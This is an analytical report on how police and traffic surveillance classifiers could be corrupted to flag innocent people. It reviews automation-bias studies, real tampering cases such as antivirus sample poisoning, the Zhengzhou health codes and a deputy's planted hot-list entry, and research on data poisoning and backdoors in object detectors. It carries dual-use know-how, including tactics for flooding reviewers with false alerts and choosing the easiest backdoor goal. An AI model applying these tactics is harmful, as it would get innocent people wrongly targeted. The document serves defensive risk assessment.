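Psychologists have studied how well people correct a machine's mistakes, mostly in laboratories. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

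In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested whether professionals match faces more accurately than students. They showed participants a photograph and a list of similar faces that the software had picked from a passport database, and asked whether the person was on the list. Participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. A few hours of instruction on Omnilert may therefore improve a reviewer's judgment of images less than the Inspector General's recommendations imply, though it could still teach a principal whom to call.

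A second reviewer may also be influenced by the first reviewer's decision. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw an earlier decision on the pair, which shifted their own judgement towards it. The effect was about the same whether they believed the decision came from a computer or a human. If a vendor's staff approve an image before the school district sees it, the district's reviewers could feel similar pressure to agree, although at Kenwood they disagreed.

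#### When real threats are rare

Reviewers of weapon alerts hardly ever see a real gun. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) studied the effect of such rarity on volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues followed this up in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They concluded that the volunteers had become more inclined to answer "no", not worse at telling targets from other objects. This helps a harmless student, because a reviewer who expects every alert to be false is more likely to dismiss the one about a bag of crisps. But the reviewer may also dismiss a real gun. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped the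 volunteers keep their standards steady, so a school district could try mixing test images of real guns into its reviewers' work.

People also adjust how often they respond to an alarm based on how often it has been genuine. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. Most of the others responded to nearly all of them or nearly none.

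Roseville's staff apparently caught every misread plate before it led to a stop, which is surprisingly good given the results of these experiments. Their task is easier, though. A dispatcher compares two short strings of characters and can point to the character that differs, whereas a reviewer in Baltimore County has to decide what a blurry shape is. Roseville's dispatchers also knew from experience that most alerts were wrong, so they had good reason to look for the error. A department whose cameras were right 99% of the time might have fewer misreads but catch a smaller share of them.

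### Getting a false alarm past the reviewers

Someone who wants to use a classifier to harm a particular person has to deceive the human reviewers as well as the software. If the software reports a gun but the picture plainly shows an umbrella, the attack will usually fail because the reviewer will see the umbrella. An attack is more likely to work if the image is ambiguous to people too, or if the attacker has corrupted the record that reviewers check, for example with a false entry on a hot list.

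Repetition could also help the attacker. If reviewers approve 4% of false alerts and judge each one independently, the chance that they approve at least one of *n* false alerts about the same person is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which reaches 50% after 17 alerts. In practice the judgements would not be independent. Reviewers who had dismissed ten alerts about the same student would probably dismiss the eleventh without much thought, and some might report the pattern to the vendor.

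A flood of false alarms about many different people would put more strain on the reviewers. If each alert takes two minutes, as at Kenwood, 200 a day would take nearly seven hours of a reviewer's time, and the district used three people. They would have to hurry or hand some of the work to less experienced staff. The experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that reviewers would also dismiss alerts more readily, since real guns would be an even smaller share of what they saw. That would help an attacker who wanted a real weapon to go unnoticed. It would be less useful for getting an innocent person arrested, unless the hurried reviewers began to approve alerts as a precaution.

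The Kenwood case suggests that a flood of false alerts could also cause harm even if reviewers cancel every one correctly. If each alert went to 15 phones, 200 alerts a day would create 3,000 chances for someone to miss the cancellation and call the police. Requiring a trained person to review every alert would not prevent this, because three people had already reviewed the one at Kenwood.

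## Documented attempts to corrupt classifiers in use

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, selects four prominent cases of data poisoning, none of which involves a camera, a plate reader or a traffic system. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed with their messages in 2016. Another is a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Google's and Microsoft's accounts of attacks on their own products also describe no surveillance case. Two long lists of plate reader abuse by American police consist mostly of officers looking up people they knew. None of these works contains a confirmed case of someone corrupting a public surveillance or traffic classifier so that it flagged harmless people.

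Several cases resemble the corruption of a classifier used in policing. In some, people attacked an automated system outside policing. In others, officials changed the records of a public monitoring system without altering any model.

| Case | What people tampered with | Error | How it came out | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | User feedback | Spam treated as harmless (attempted) | Google noticed | Unnamed spammers |
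| Microsoft's antivirus, 2013 | Shared sample files | Harmless files flagged | Customers complained | Unknown |
| Google Maps in Berlin, 2020 | Live location data | Empty street shown as jammed | The artist published a video | Simon Weckert |
| Health codes in Zhengzhou, 2022 | Status records | Healthy people marked as infection risks | Bank customers complained | Five people punished after an official inquiry |
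| Los Angeles gang records, 2018 | Interview cards | People allegedly mislabelled as gang members | A mother complained | Disputed |
| Florida plate reader, 2026 | Hot list | Innocent woman's car flagged | The sheriff's office investigated | A deputy, who admitted it |

### Reporting spam as harmless mail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports of its mistakes. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how advanced groups of spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter's decision boundary so that later spam would get through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say that any of them worked.

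Such an attack might work if one account can submit many reports. Suppose 10,000 users each submit one report on a kind of email, and 9,500 of them mark it as spam. An attacker with 1,000 accounts then submits 20 "not spam" reports from each. The share of reports marking the email as spam falls from 95% to 32% (9,500 out of 30,000). If Google counted only one report per account, the share would still be 86% (9,500 out of 11,000). Bursztein recommends such a limit and suggests testing each new version of a classifier on a reference set before using it.

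The spammers wanted a threat to pass as harmless, but Bursztein says people also abuse feedback to get good content flagged, out of revenge or to hurt a competitor. His examples are weaker evidence that a classifier was corrupted. In one, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in 2017, which could lower its ranking in app stores without retraining a classifier.

He also describes attackers who added fake likes to other people's legitimate posts, sometimes to get Google to punish the owners. Even when the classifier correctly identifies the likes as fake, the wrong person can be blamed. This is much closer to framing someone than the Gmail attacks are, and it doesn't require changing the model.

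### Harmless printer software flagged as malware

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small file utility as malicious. Microsoft fixed the error within eight hours, but it affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* by Jia and Batchelder (2013), who both worked at Microsoft. They found that someone had sent the company's automated systems hundreds of specially altered clean files the day before the false alarms began.

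The slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) explain how the attack worked. The attacker took harmless programs, inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to recognize malware, and submitted the files anonymously to VirusTotal, which collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies. Several companies' products flagged the files, and the companies passed them on to each other. Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and automatically produced a new detection pattern. It based the pattern on the clean part of the code, so the pattern also matched the genuine program on customers' computers.

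This is the best-documented case of an attacker making a working system treat something harmless as a threat. As in the virus scanner attack that Suciu and colleagues describe, the attacker did not have to alter the victim's copy of the program. However, Microsoft's system generated patterns to match, which is not quite the same as learning a decision boundary from labelled examples.

In a further attack starting in late April, someone submitted about 2,000 junk files, apparently to find one whose short digital fingerprint matched that of a different file. One file's fingerprint matched that of VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old games. Batchelder and Jia worried that an attacker could next give real malware the same fingerprint as a chosen victim's software, so that antivirus products would attack that software. They searched three months of records for signs of this and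 found six suspicious events, but even with the files in hand, Microsoft could not tell whether anyone had used the weakness against a particular target.

#### Was Kaspersky responsible?

In 2015, Reuters reported that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years. Reuters relied on two anonymous former employees, who said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish competitors he thought were copying his software. The company denied this and said that in November 2012 someone had manipulated its own software into flagging files from the gaming platform Steam, among others. iTnews carried the Reuters story under the title *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*.

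The attacks on antivirus companies were real, but the case against Kaspersky is weak. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. An executive at Avast, another target, suspected skilled malware writers who wanted to have some fun.

KrebsOnSecurity (2015) interviewed Boris Sharov, head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals. His doubts are somewhat more credible because a competitor has little obvious reason to defend Kaspersky. However, Dr.Web had run similar tests of other companies' products, so he may have wanted to make such tests look respectable.

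Kaspersky did openly run one experiment, in which VirusTotal received ten harmless files that Kaspersky's product had labelled as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. Accounts differ on whether Kaspersky or a German computer magazine made the files. Dr.Web's test was arguably more striking, because Dr.Web told a testing laboratory that its two slightly altered files were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of all the products did. Sharov blamed companies that copied each other's verdicts without checking the files.

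### A traffic jam made of phones

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart full of phones travelling through Berlin while Google Maps showed the almost empty streets around it as jammed. He told Android Authority that he used 99 phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card. All were running Maps for navigation, so Google's software apparently registered 99 slow-moving users.

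According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the fake jam did not appear if the cart stood still, and it disappeared whenever a car passed at normal speed. Faking a jam on a busy road would therefore have been much harder.

Weckert took credit for it, so it is clear who was responsible. The evidence that it worked is his video and his own account, but a Google Maps engineer said he believed it was possible, and Google joked about it in its reply without disputing it. Weckert gave Google's model misleading live data without changing the model itself, and the error would have lasted only as long as he kept the phones moving.

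### Officials who changed the records

The clearest case of people deliberately making a public monitoring system flag harmless people comes from Zhengzhou, capital of Henan province in China. During the COVID-19 pandemic, residents carried a colour-coded health pass on their phones. Green let them enter public places, and red meant they might be infected and had to quarantine. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks that had blocked withdrawals travelled to Henan to get their money or protest, and found that their codes had turned red.

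An official inquiry found that 1,317 customers had received red codes for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Of these, 871 were outside the province, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. (Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) gives a higher figure, "thousands" of citizens.) The authorities punished the two senior officials who made the decision and the three other people who carried it out.

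The customers exposed the scheme by comparing their experiences and complaining online and to journalists. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one woman said that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red, and that all of them turned green again the same day after heavy media coverage. The inquiry's announcement left out how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. About three weeks after the punishments, more depositors found their codes red again, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). This may have been deliberate, or it may have been caused by an error or an uncorrected old record.

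#### The gang database in California

Intent was much harder to prove in Los Angeles. Police there used to fill out interview cards about people they stopped, and entries from these cards went into CalGang, a state database of alleged gang members. In 2018 a mother complained that officers had wrongly labelled her young son a gang member. Prosecutors later charged six officers with falsifying cards. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced a 59-count complaint against the first three in *Three LAPD Officers Charged With Conspiracy, Falsifying Information* (2020). Prosecutors alleged that officers had written that people admitted to gang membership when body-camera footage showed that they had denied it or had not been asked. Some of the false information led to wrongful entries in the database, according to the office's *Additional LAPD Officers Charged With Falsifying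 Information* (2020).

A judge then dismissed the charges against three of the officers because the police department had never clearly defined a "self-admitted" gang member and had let officers count their own reading of tattoos and behaviour as an admission. Prosecutors declined to charge 25 others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cases against LAPD officers accused of making false gang claims fall apart* (2022). Three officers still faced charges, and prosecutors also accused them of inventing gang members who did not exist. HeySoCal's *Charges dismissed against 2 LAPD officers accused of falsifying gang records* (2022) reported the dismissal of charges against two more officers within a week.

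The judge's ruling does not mean that the labels were correct, and California's attorney general had already barred police across the state from using the Los Angeles entries. But under the ruling, much of the blame falls on category drift, because the department's own rules had stretched the meaning of "gang member". A classifier trained on those records would have learned the wrong boundary whether the officers had lied or followed their supervisors' training.

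#### A plate added to a hot list

In early 2026, a sheriff's deputy in the Florida Keys, Lamar Roman, used a plate reader to follow a woman he had met while working as a security guard on the set of a television show. He looked up her driving licence to find her number plate, then added the plate to a hot list on a system called Guardian. The cameras then sent him live alerts about her car. Reason's *Florida Police Officer Used Mass Surveillance Network to Stalk Romantic Interest* (2026) reports that he sped after her, nearly caused a head-on collision, and pulled her over. In a recorded interview, he admitted to the searches and the hot list entry. The sheriff's office fired him and arrested him on a felony charge of computer misuse, according to Goodhue in the Miami Herald.

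In this documented case, Roman deliberately put a harmless woman on a police list. The cameras read her plate correctly and matched it to an entry that should not have been there. But Roman wanted the alerts for himself, so he did not have to convince a colleague that she was dangerous. None of the cases here clearly involves an officer who falsely listed a car as stolen and waited for someone else to stop it.

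### How common is deliberate corruption?

Figures on how often attackers try come from individual companies and cover only the attempts those companies noticed. In 2013, Microsoft was receiving thousands of altered files and suspicious reports a month. A former AVG executive told Reuters that his company had faced about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years. Neither figure shows how many organisations have had their models poisoned, or how many attempts succeeded.

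The evidence on police misuse is better, although most of it concerns searches. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases, or about one for every 3,000 of its 140,000 active users. The true rate is probably higher, because these are only the officers who were caught.

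The number of known cases also depends on who is looking for them. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* dates nearly 30 cases to the four months from August 2026, compared with just over 20 in the first seven months of the year. It seems likelier that more officers were found out than that more started stalking people, because reporters had begun to go through search logs and uncovered several of the new cases that way. In the institute's earlier review, most cases had emerged through victims' complaints and only a few through internal checks.

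Victims of a poisoned camera system would have much less evidence of the attack. If the public learned of only 5% of successful attacks, there would be about an even chance that it had heard of none after thirteen attacks (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). If it learned of half, the chance would be about one in 8,000. The lack of a known case is therefore reasonable evidence against large, crude attacks, which would probably produce many complaints at once, as happened at Microsoft and in Zhengzhou. It is very weak evidence against an attack on one person, who would have no other victims to compare experiences with and whose case would look like an ordinary false alarm.

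It is also possible that nobody has tried to corrupt a classifier because there are easier ways to misuse these systems. Roman needed only a login and a plate number, and the officials in Zhengzhou just had to give an order.

### Which weaknesses police and traffic systems share

Gmail's spam filter is exposed to manipulation because anyone can open an account and send feedback. Weapon detection is more closed, because the alerts that Omnilert uses to improve its system are dismissed by reviewers rather than the public. To copy the spammers' attack, someone would need to gain access to reviewers' accounts or stage scenes that reviewers label wrongly. The attack would also be harder to hide, since a handful of reviewers is much easier to audit than millions of email users.

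A more serious weakness is that antivirus companies accepted each other's verdicts, much as police departments that use plate readers accept each other's hot lists. In Oakland, other agencies' lists accounted for about 30% of the alerts in 2025. A false entry can reach officers who know nothing about the person who made it. Batchelder told Reuters that the antivirus industry's systems "were based on trust". Microsoft responded by asking companies to vouch for the origin of the samples they shared, and it stopped its automation from giving extra weight to files because other products had flagged them. Police could similarly require every shared entry to include the name of the officer who made it and a report number that the receiving agency can check.

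Some traffic systems are easier to feed false live data than others. Weckert could imitate 99 drivers because phones report their own positions. A wire loop or a roadside camera would not have registered his phones as cars, so a road authority that compares phone data with its own sensors should be able to spot a fake jam like his.

Existing checks on plate readers might not catch a planted hot list entry. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional tool that scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated queries about the same car. It could well have caught the Georgia police chief who, according to the Post, looked up his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. But a single hot list entry can produce live alerts without further searches, so a tool that looks only for repeated searches could miss it.

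## Laboratory experiments with corrupted training data

Researchers have poisoned the training data of many classifiers similar to those that police and road authorities use, and measured the results. The basic effect is easiest to see in a detector that reduces each picture to a single number.

### Twenty wrong labels

In an invented example, harmless pictures score 2 on average and pictures of threats score 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer trains the detector on 100 examples of each kind, and the detector sets its boundary midway between the two averages, at 5. A harmless picture causes a false alarm only if it scores at least three standard deviations above the harmless average, which happens about 0.13% of the time.

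An attacker adds 20 pictures that score 2, like ordinary harmless pictures, but labels them "threat". The average score of the "threat" examples falls to (100 × 8 + 20 × 2) / 120 = 7, so the boundary moves to 4.5 and false alarms rise to 0.62%.

| Mislabelled pictures added | Boundary | False alarms | Missed threats | Accuracy on a balanced clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 99.87% |
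| 20 | 4.5 | 0.62% | 0.02% | 99.68% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.28% | 0.003% | 98.86% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 6.68% | under 0.001% | 96.66% |

The developer would probably not notice the 20 pictures. On a clean test with equal numbers of harmless and threatening pictures, accuracy falls only from 99.87% to 99.68%, or from about one mistake in 1,000 pictures to about three. The detector also misses fewer real threats, which might look like an improvement. But nearly every picture in daily use is harmless, so the staff who review alerts would see more than four times as many false alerts.

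Real detectors use thousands of features instead of one score. This gives an attacker more choice, because a small batch of poisoned examples may shift one part of the decision boundary and leave the rest roughly where it was.

### What the attacker is aiming at

Some poisoning degrades the whole model. In the example, adding 100 mislabelled pictures raises the false alarm rate to nearly 7% and cuts accuracy on the balanced test by about three percentage points. This would suit an attacker who wants to overwhelm the reviewers or discredit the system, but any developer who tests the model should notice it.

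Targeted poisoning aims to make a classifier misjudge a particular input or group. In a detector that uses a single score, for example, lowering the alarm boundary from 5 to 4.5 flags a student whose pictures usually score 4.7, along with everyone else who scores between 4.5 and 5. In a more complicated detector, the attacker can try to move the boundary only around that student, much as in the attack on a virus scanner that Suciu and colleagues describe.

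A backdoor makes a classifier give the wrong answer when a trigger is present. Suppose the detector's score can also depend on whether someone wears a certain badge, and the attacker adds pictures of harmless people with the badge, labelled "threat". The detector might learn to add 4 points for the badge. A harmless person who scores 2 without the badge would score 6 with it and set off an alarm. Nobody in the developer's test pictures wears the badge, so accuracy stays at 99.87%.

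Targeted poisoning affects particular unaltered inputs, whereas a backdoor carries over to any input with the trigger, as Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. To frame someone by targeted poisoning, an attacker must therefore know in advance roughly how the victim will look on camera. A backdoor doesn't require this, but the trigger has to be in view with the victim. (Someone who feeds false counts to a working traffic signal has neither problem, because that attack leaves the training data alone.)

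### Trucks that became cars

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a classifier to tell six types of vehicle apart by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. He relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the data, as cars. Averaged over three training runs, the poisoned classifier misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

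Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. If a classifier gets every example of one group wrong but treats everything else as before, its accuracy falls by at most that group's share of the test examples. For trucks, that is at most 2.7 percentage points.

The same arithmetic applies to harmless people. If people carrying musical instruments appear in 0.1% of a weapon detector's test pictures, the detector could flag all of them and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A developer who checks accuracy separately for each category would quickly see that the classifier no longer recognizes trucks, but could easily miss this error because people carrying instruments are only a small part of the "no weapon" category.

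Dahme's result should be read with caution. The 48 poisoned recordings were only 0.5% of the data, but they were about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. The test set also contained few trucks. When Dahme added a trigger to the poisoned recordings, the classifier labelled 94.87% of trucks as cars (which matches 37 out of 39) whether or not the trigger was present, because the wrong labels alone were enough to cause the errors.

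Accuracy did not fall at all, which is also odd. Dahme says the unpoisoned classifier mistook almost no trucks for cars. If it had recognized nearly all trucks correctly, misclassifying 96% of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. He considers a drop of about that size too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Alternatively, the unpoisoned classifier may already have mistaken many trucks for something else, such as buses, in which case the poisoning did less harm than the 95.7% suggests.

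Mistaking a truck for a car might let a heavy vehicle enter a weight-restricted zone unnoticed, but it isn't a false alarm. The experiments that most closely resemble a false gun alert involve object detectors.

### Four ways to corrupt an object detector

A backdoor in an object detector can change which objects it reports as well as how it labels them. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four goals for a backdoor and tested them on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, two detectors common at the time. The trigger was a small mark added digitally to the pictures. The first three goals were to make the detector report a person, and the last was to make it miss one.

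| Effect of the mark | Training images poisoned | Success rate | Success rate after further training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object appears where there is none | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| The marked object gets a false label | 30% | 59–88% | about 18% |
| Every object in the image gets the false label | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
| The marked object vanishes | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

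The first two goals are the most useful for making a harmless person look like a threat. If the false label were "gun" instead of "person", the detector could report a gun beside an empty-handed student, or mistake the student's umbrella for one. Relabelling everything in view would also cause false alarms, but a reviewer who saw every chair in the canteen labelled a gun would realize that the software was faulty. Making objects vanish helps someone carrying a real weapon.

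Making the detector report a nonexistent object was the easiest of the four attacks. It had the highest success rate and used the smallest share of poisoned images. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to memorize the mark for this attack, but to relabel or hide a real object, it has to learn to give the mark more weight than all of the object's visible features.

The invented people had an average confidence score above 0.95 out of 1, so an operator couldn't remove them by raising the threshold slightly, and a reviewer who looked at the score would see no sign of uncertainty.

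The last column of the table matters because many developers download a detector that someone else has trained and then train it further on their own pictures. Chan and colleagues simulated this by training a detector on a poisoned collection of images and retraining it on a clean one. The relabelling attack mostly failed after retraining, apparently because the two collections showed the same kinds of object differently. The detector still labelled about 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions. The attack that makes the detector report nonexistent objects remained almost fully effective, because the mark that triggers it looked the same whatever else the pictures contained.

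#### Poisoning with every label correct

Chan and colleagues changed the labels as well as the pictures, so an inspector might find a "person" label on an empty stretch of road. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, left every label correct. They altered only pictures that contained the chosen object, a hair dryer, so that the detector came to associate their mark with hair dryers. When they put the mark on an empty background, four detectors reported a hair dryer there in 92–99% of tests, compared with at most 0.4% for unpoisoned detectors.

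Cheng and colleagues altered 0.16% of the training images, or about 190 out of 118,000. The share was this small because hair dryers are rare in the collection, and they altered every picture of one. Dahme's 0.5% was also concentrated in one rare group. Pictures of guns are presumably common in a weapon detector's training data, so an attacker who had to alter all of them would need to alter a much larger share of the collection. Cheng and colleagues don't test how well the attack works if most pictures of the chosen object are left unaltered.

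The backdoor also worked on unfamiliar pictures from a separate collection of driving footage, where the mark produced a false object 91% of the time. Further training on about 21,000 clean images hardly weakened the backdoor.

### One object with two labels

A relabelling attack can look more successful than it is, because a detector may draw several boxes around the same object and report both the false label and the correct one. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by measuring how many marked objects received the false label and how many the detector also still recognized correctly.

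The researchers first tried the method of Chan and colleagues on newer detectors. On FCOS, 99% of marked objects received the false label, but 76% also kept the correct one. On Faster R-CNN and DINO, 45% and 58% of marked objects kept the correct label. Earlier studies had counted objects with both labels as successes.

Dunnett and colleagues then changed the training process. Training normally penalizes the model for each mistake and adjusts it to reduce the total penalty. They added a second penalty for confidently giving a marked object its correct label. This penalty is close to zero when the model's score for the correct label is low, and it grows steadily as the score rises above a set level. The model can avoid it only by no longer giving marked objects their correct label. The penalty never applies to unmarked objects, so it puts little pressure on the model to change how it labels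 them.

With this change, the share of objects that kept their correct label fell to about 3% on FCOS and Faster R-CNN and below 2% on DINO. Between 97% and 99% still received the false label. On ordinary pictures, FCOS's score on a standard measure for detectors barely changed, falling from 39.2 to 38.2 out of 100. DINO's score fell more, from 50.4 to 44.7, and a developer with a clean version for comparison might well notice.

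#### Who could carry this out

The new method requires control of the training process, and Dunnett and colleagues also poisoned half of the training images. A contractor who trains the detector for a police supplier has this control, as does anyone who publishes a pretrained model for others to download, but a person who just walks past a camera or uploads a few pictures does not. Dunnett and colleagues consider such an attack realistic because companies often outsource training or build on models from elsewhere.

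They also found that poisoned data alone were unreliable. Even when they poisoned every image they could, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still gave some marked objects both labels. On DINO and another detector, YOLOv5, the older method worked better, but only once they had poisoned more than half of the images.

This conclusion covers relabelling and vanishing, but not invented objects, for which Dunnett and colleagues say existing methods already perform well. An attacker who wants a false gun alert could therefore choose the easier goal of making the system detect a gun that isn't there, without tampering with its training.

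Even for relabelling, the double labels matter less to an attacker who wants a false alarm. If a detector labels an umbrella both "umbrella" and "gun", a system that sends an alert for every gun will still send one. The correct label is mainly a problem for an attacker who wants to disguise a real gun, because it would still set off the alarm. The older method's 99% on FCOS was already enough to cause a false alert. A reviewer who saw both labels might be more suspicious of the alert, but a system that shows only the gun label would hide the contradiction.

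Retraining on a few clean images may not make a poisoned detector safe. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their poisoned detectors on 50 or 100 clean images of traffic signs, most of the backdoors remained a serious threat.

### Objects in front of a real camera

Most of these experiments added the trigger to the picture digitally. To do that to a working security camera, an attacker would have to edit the video feed. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later paper on backdoors in object detectors, treats this as a weakness of digital triggers and describes the field as in its early stages. A trigger that someone can wear or carry would be more practical.

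#### Faces

To test this on face recognition, Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary items, such as sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. They trained three kinds of model to recognize the volunteers, with poisoned pictures making up 25% of the training data. For six of the seven items, the models mistook a person wearing the item for the person the attacker had chosen in 81–100% of test pictures. Without a trigger item, they gave about 10% of pictures the chosen name, as expected with ten people.

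Earrings worked less well, at 58–85%, because the models relied most on the middle of the face. Blurring, compression and noise in the test pictures did not generally stop the attack, at least for the larger items. This matters for security cameras, which often produce poor images.

Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary pictures as negligible, which is true of only one of their three models. That model still recognized 98–100% of clean faces when the trigger was one of the six successful items. In the other two, accuracy on clean faces fell from 99–100% to about 90% for some items, a drop a developer would probably notice.

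The researchers also considered an attacker with less access, such as a dishonest worker who supplies only some of the pictures. This attacker controlled the pictures of 10 of the 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those pictures. The attack still succeeded 68–100% of the time, depending on the item worn. Digitally adding sunglasses or a bandana to the training pictures worked about as well as using photographs of people wearing them.

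In a surveillance system, the chosen name could be that of a wanted person, so that a passer-by in sunglasses would match the watchlist. But the experiment is some way from real police software, because its models chose among only 10 or 75 people from their training data, whereas a police face search typically compares a face with a large collection of stored photographs. Sunglasses would cause more people to be misidentified than a rare badge would, but they would also be more likely to appear in the developer's test pictures and reveal the backdoor.

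#### Traffic signs

Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on pictures with digital marks, then tested them on photographs of traffic signs with real marks attached. The results were weaker than with digital marks and varied by detector.

| Detector | Older method: false label | Older method: correct label kept | New method: false label | New method: correct label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80% | 81% | 85% | 44% |
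| Faster R-CNN | 94% | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| DINO | 80% | 22% | 82% | 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 82% | 22% | 68% | 31% |

The new method was clearly better at removing the correct label on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. The two methods differed little on DINO, and the older one was better by both measures on YOLOv5. The older method was also slightly better at producing false labels on Faster R-CNN. An attacker who didn't know which detector a road authority used would have trouble choosing between the two methods.

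#### A mug anywhere in the picture

The position and size of a trigger can matter as much as its appearance. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an older attack that always put its trigger in the same corner of the training pictures. When the trigger appeared there again, 85% of the objects in the picture received the false label. When the researchers moved it around the picture, the average fell to about 4%. In another test, a trigger that worked 87% of the time at its original size worked less than 10% of the time when shrunk to a fifth of its width.

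This would be a serious problem for someone trying to frame a pedestrian, who might cross any part of the picture at any distance from the camera. Liu and colleagues avoided it by using a real object, a mug, which they photographed from several angles and showed to the detector in many places and sizes during training. With 30% of the training images poisoned, the detector mislabeled about 85% of objects when the mug was in the original corner and 83% on average across the picture. When the mug was used to make the detector report objects that weren't there, it worked almost every time, wherever it appeared.

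Like Dunnett and colleagues, they assume that the attacker controls the training process. They also tested with photographs of the mug pasted into existing pictures. These leave out some of what a camera would see, such as shadows or a hand covering half the mug, so the success rate could be lower with a real mug in a real corridor.

### False alarms in industrial systems

Power companies and factories use classifiers to detect faults, much as road authorities use them to detect crashes. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) define a backdoor that makes the classifier report a fault in equipment that is working normally when the trigger is present. They note that these false alarms could disrupt operations and lead to unnecessary checks and repairs.

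Their main results, however, are for the opposite attack, a backdoor that made voltage faults look like normal operation. They planted it in a classifier trained on a simulated electricity network. The attack became more effective as they increased the share of poisoned training data from 10% to 40%. The classifier's accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%. They give no success rate for false alarms.

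Work on computer networks also focuses on missed attacks. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), a backdoor makes malicious network traffic look harmless to detection software. The attack worked even when the poisoned training data came from the normal traffic of a single device. Researchers may focus on missed attacks because these seem more dangerous than false alarms, but as a result, industrial experiments provide little evidence about how easily someone could cause a false alarm.

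In principle, an attacker could try to reverse Jean and Kuniyilh's method to cause false alarms. Their attack alters training examples of whatever the attacker wants the classifier to report. They hid faults by altering examples of normal operation, which every plant has in abundance. The reverse attack would have to alter examples of faults. A real plant probably has few of these, so they might be harder to reach and easier for an engineer to check. But if the hair dryer results carry over to real plants, the attacker might also need to alter only a few examples.

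### Planted entries in a matching database

An attacker can cause false matches without changing any model if the system compares images with a database. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, which examines proposed software that would check the photographs on people's phones, before encryption, against a database of known illegal images, such as child abuse material.

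The database stores a short digital fingerprint of each image rather than the image itself. The fingerprint stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the image. The software calculates the fingerprint of every new photograph, counts how many binary digits differ from each entry, and flags the photograph if the difference from any entry is small enough.

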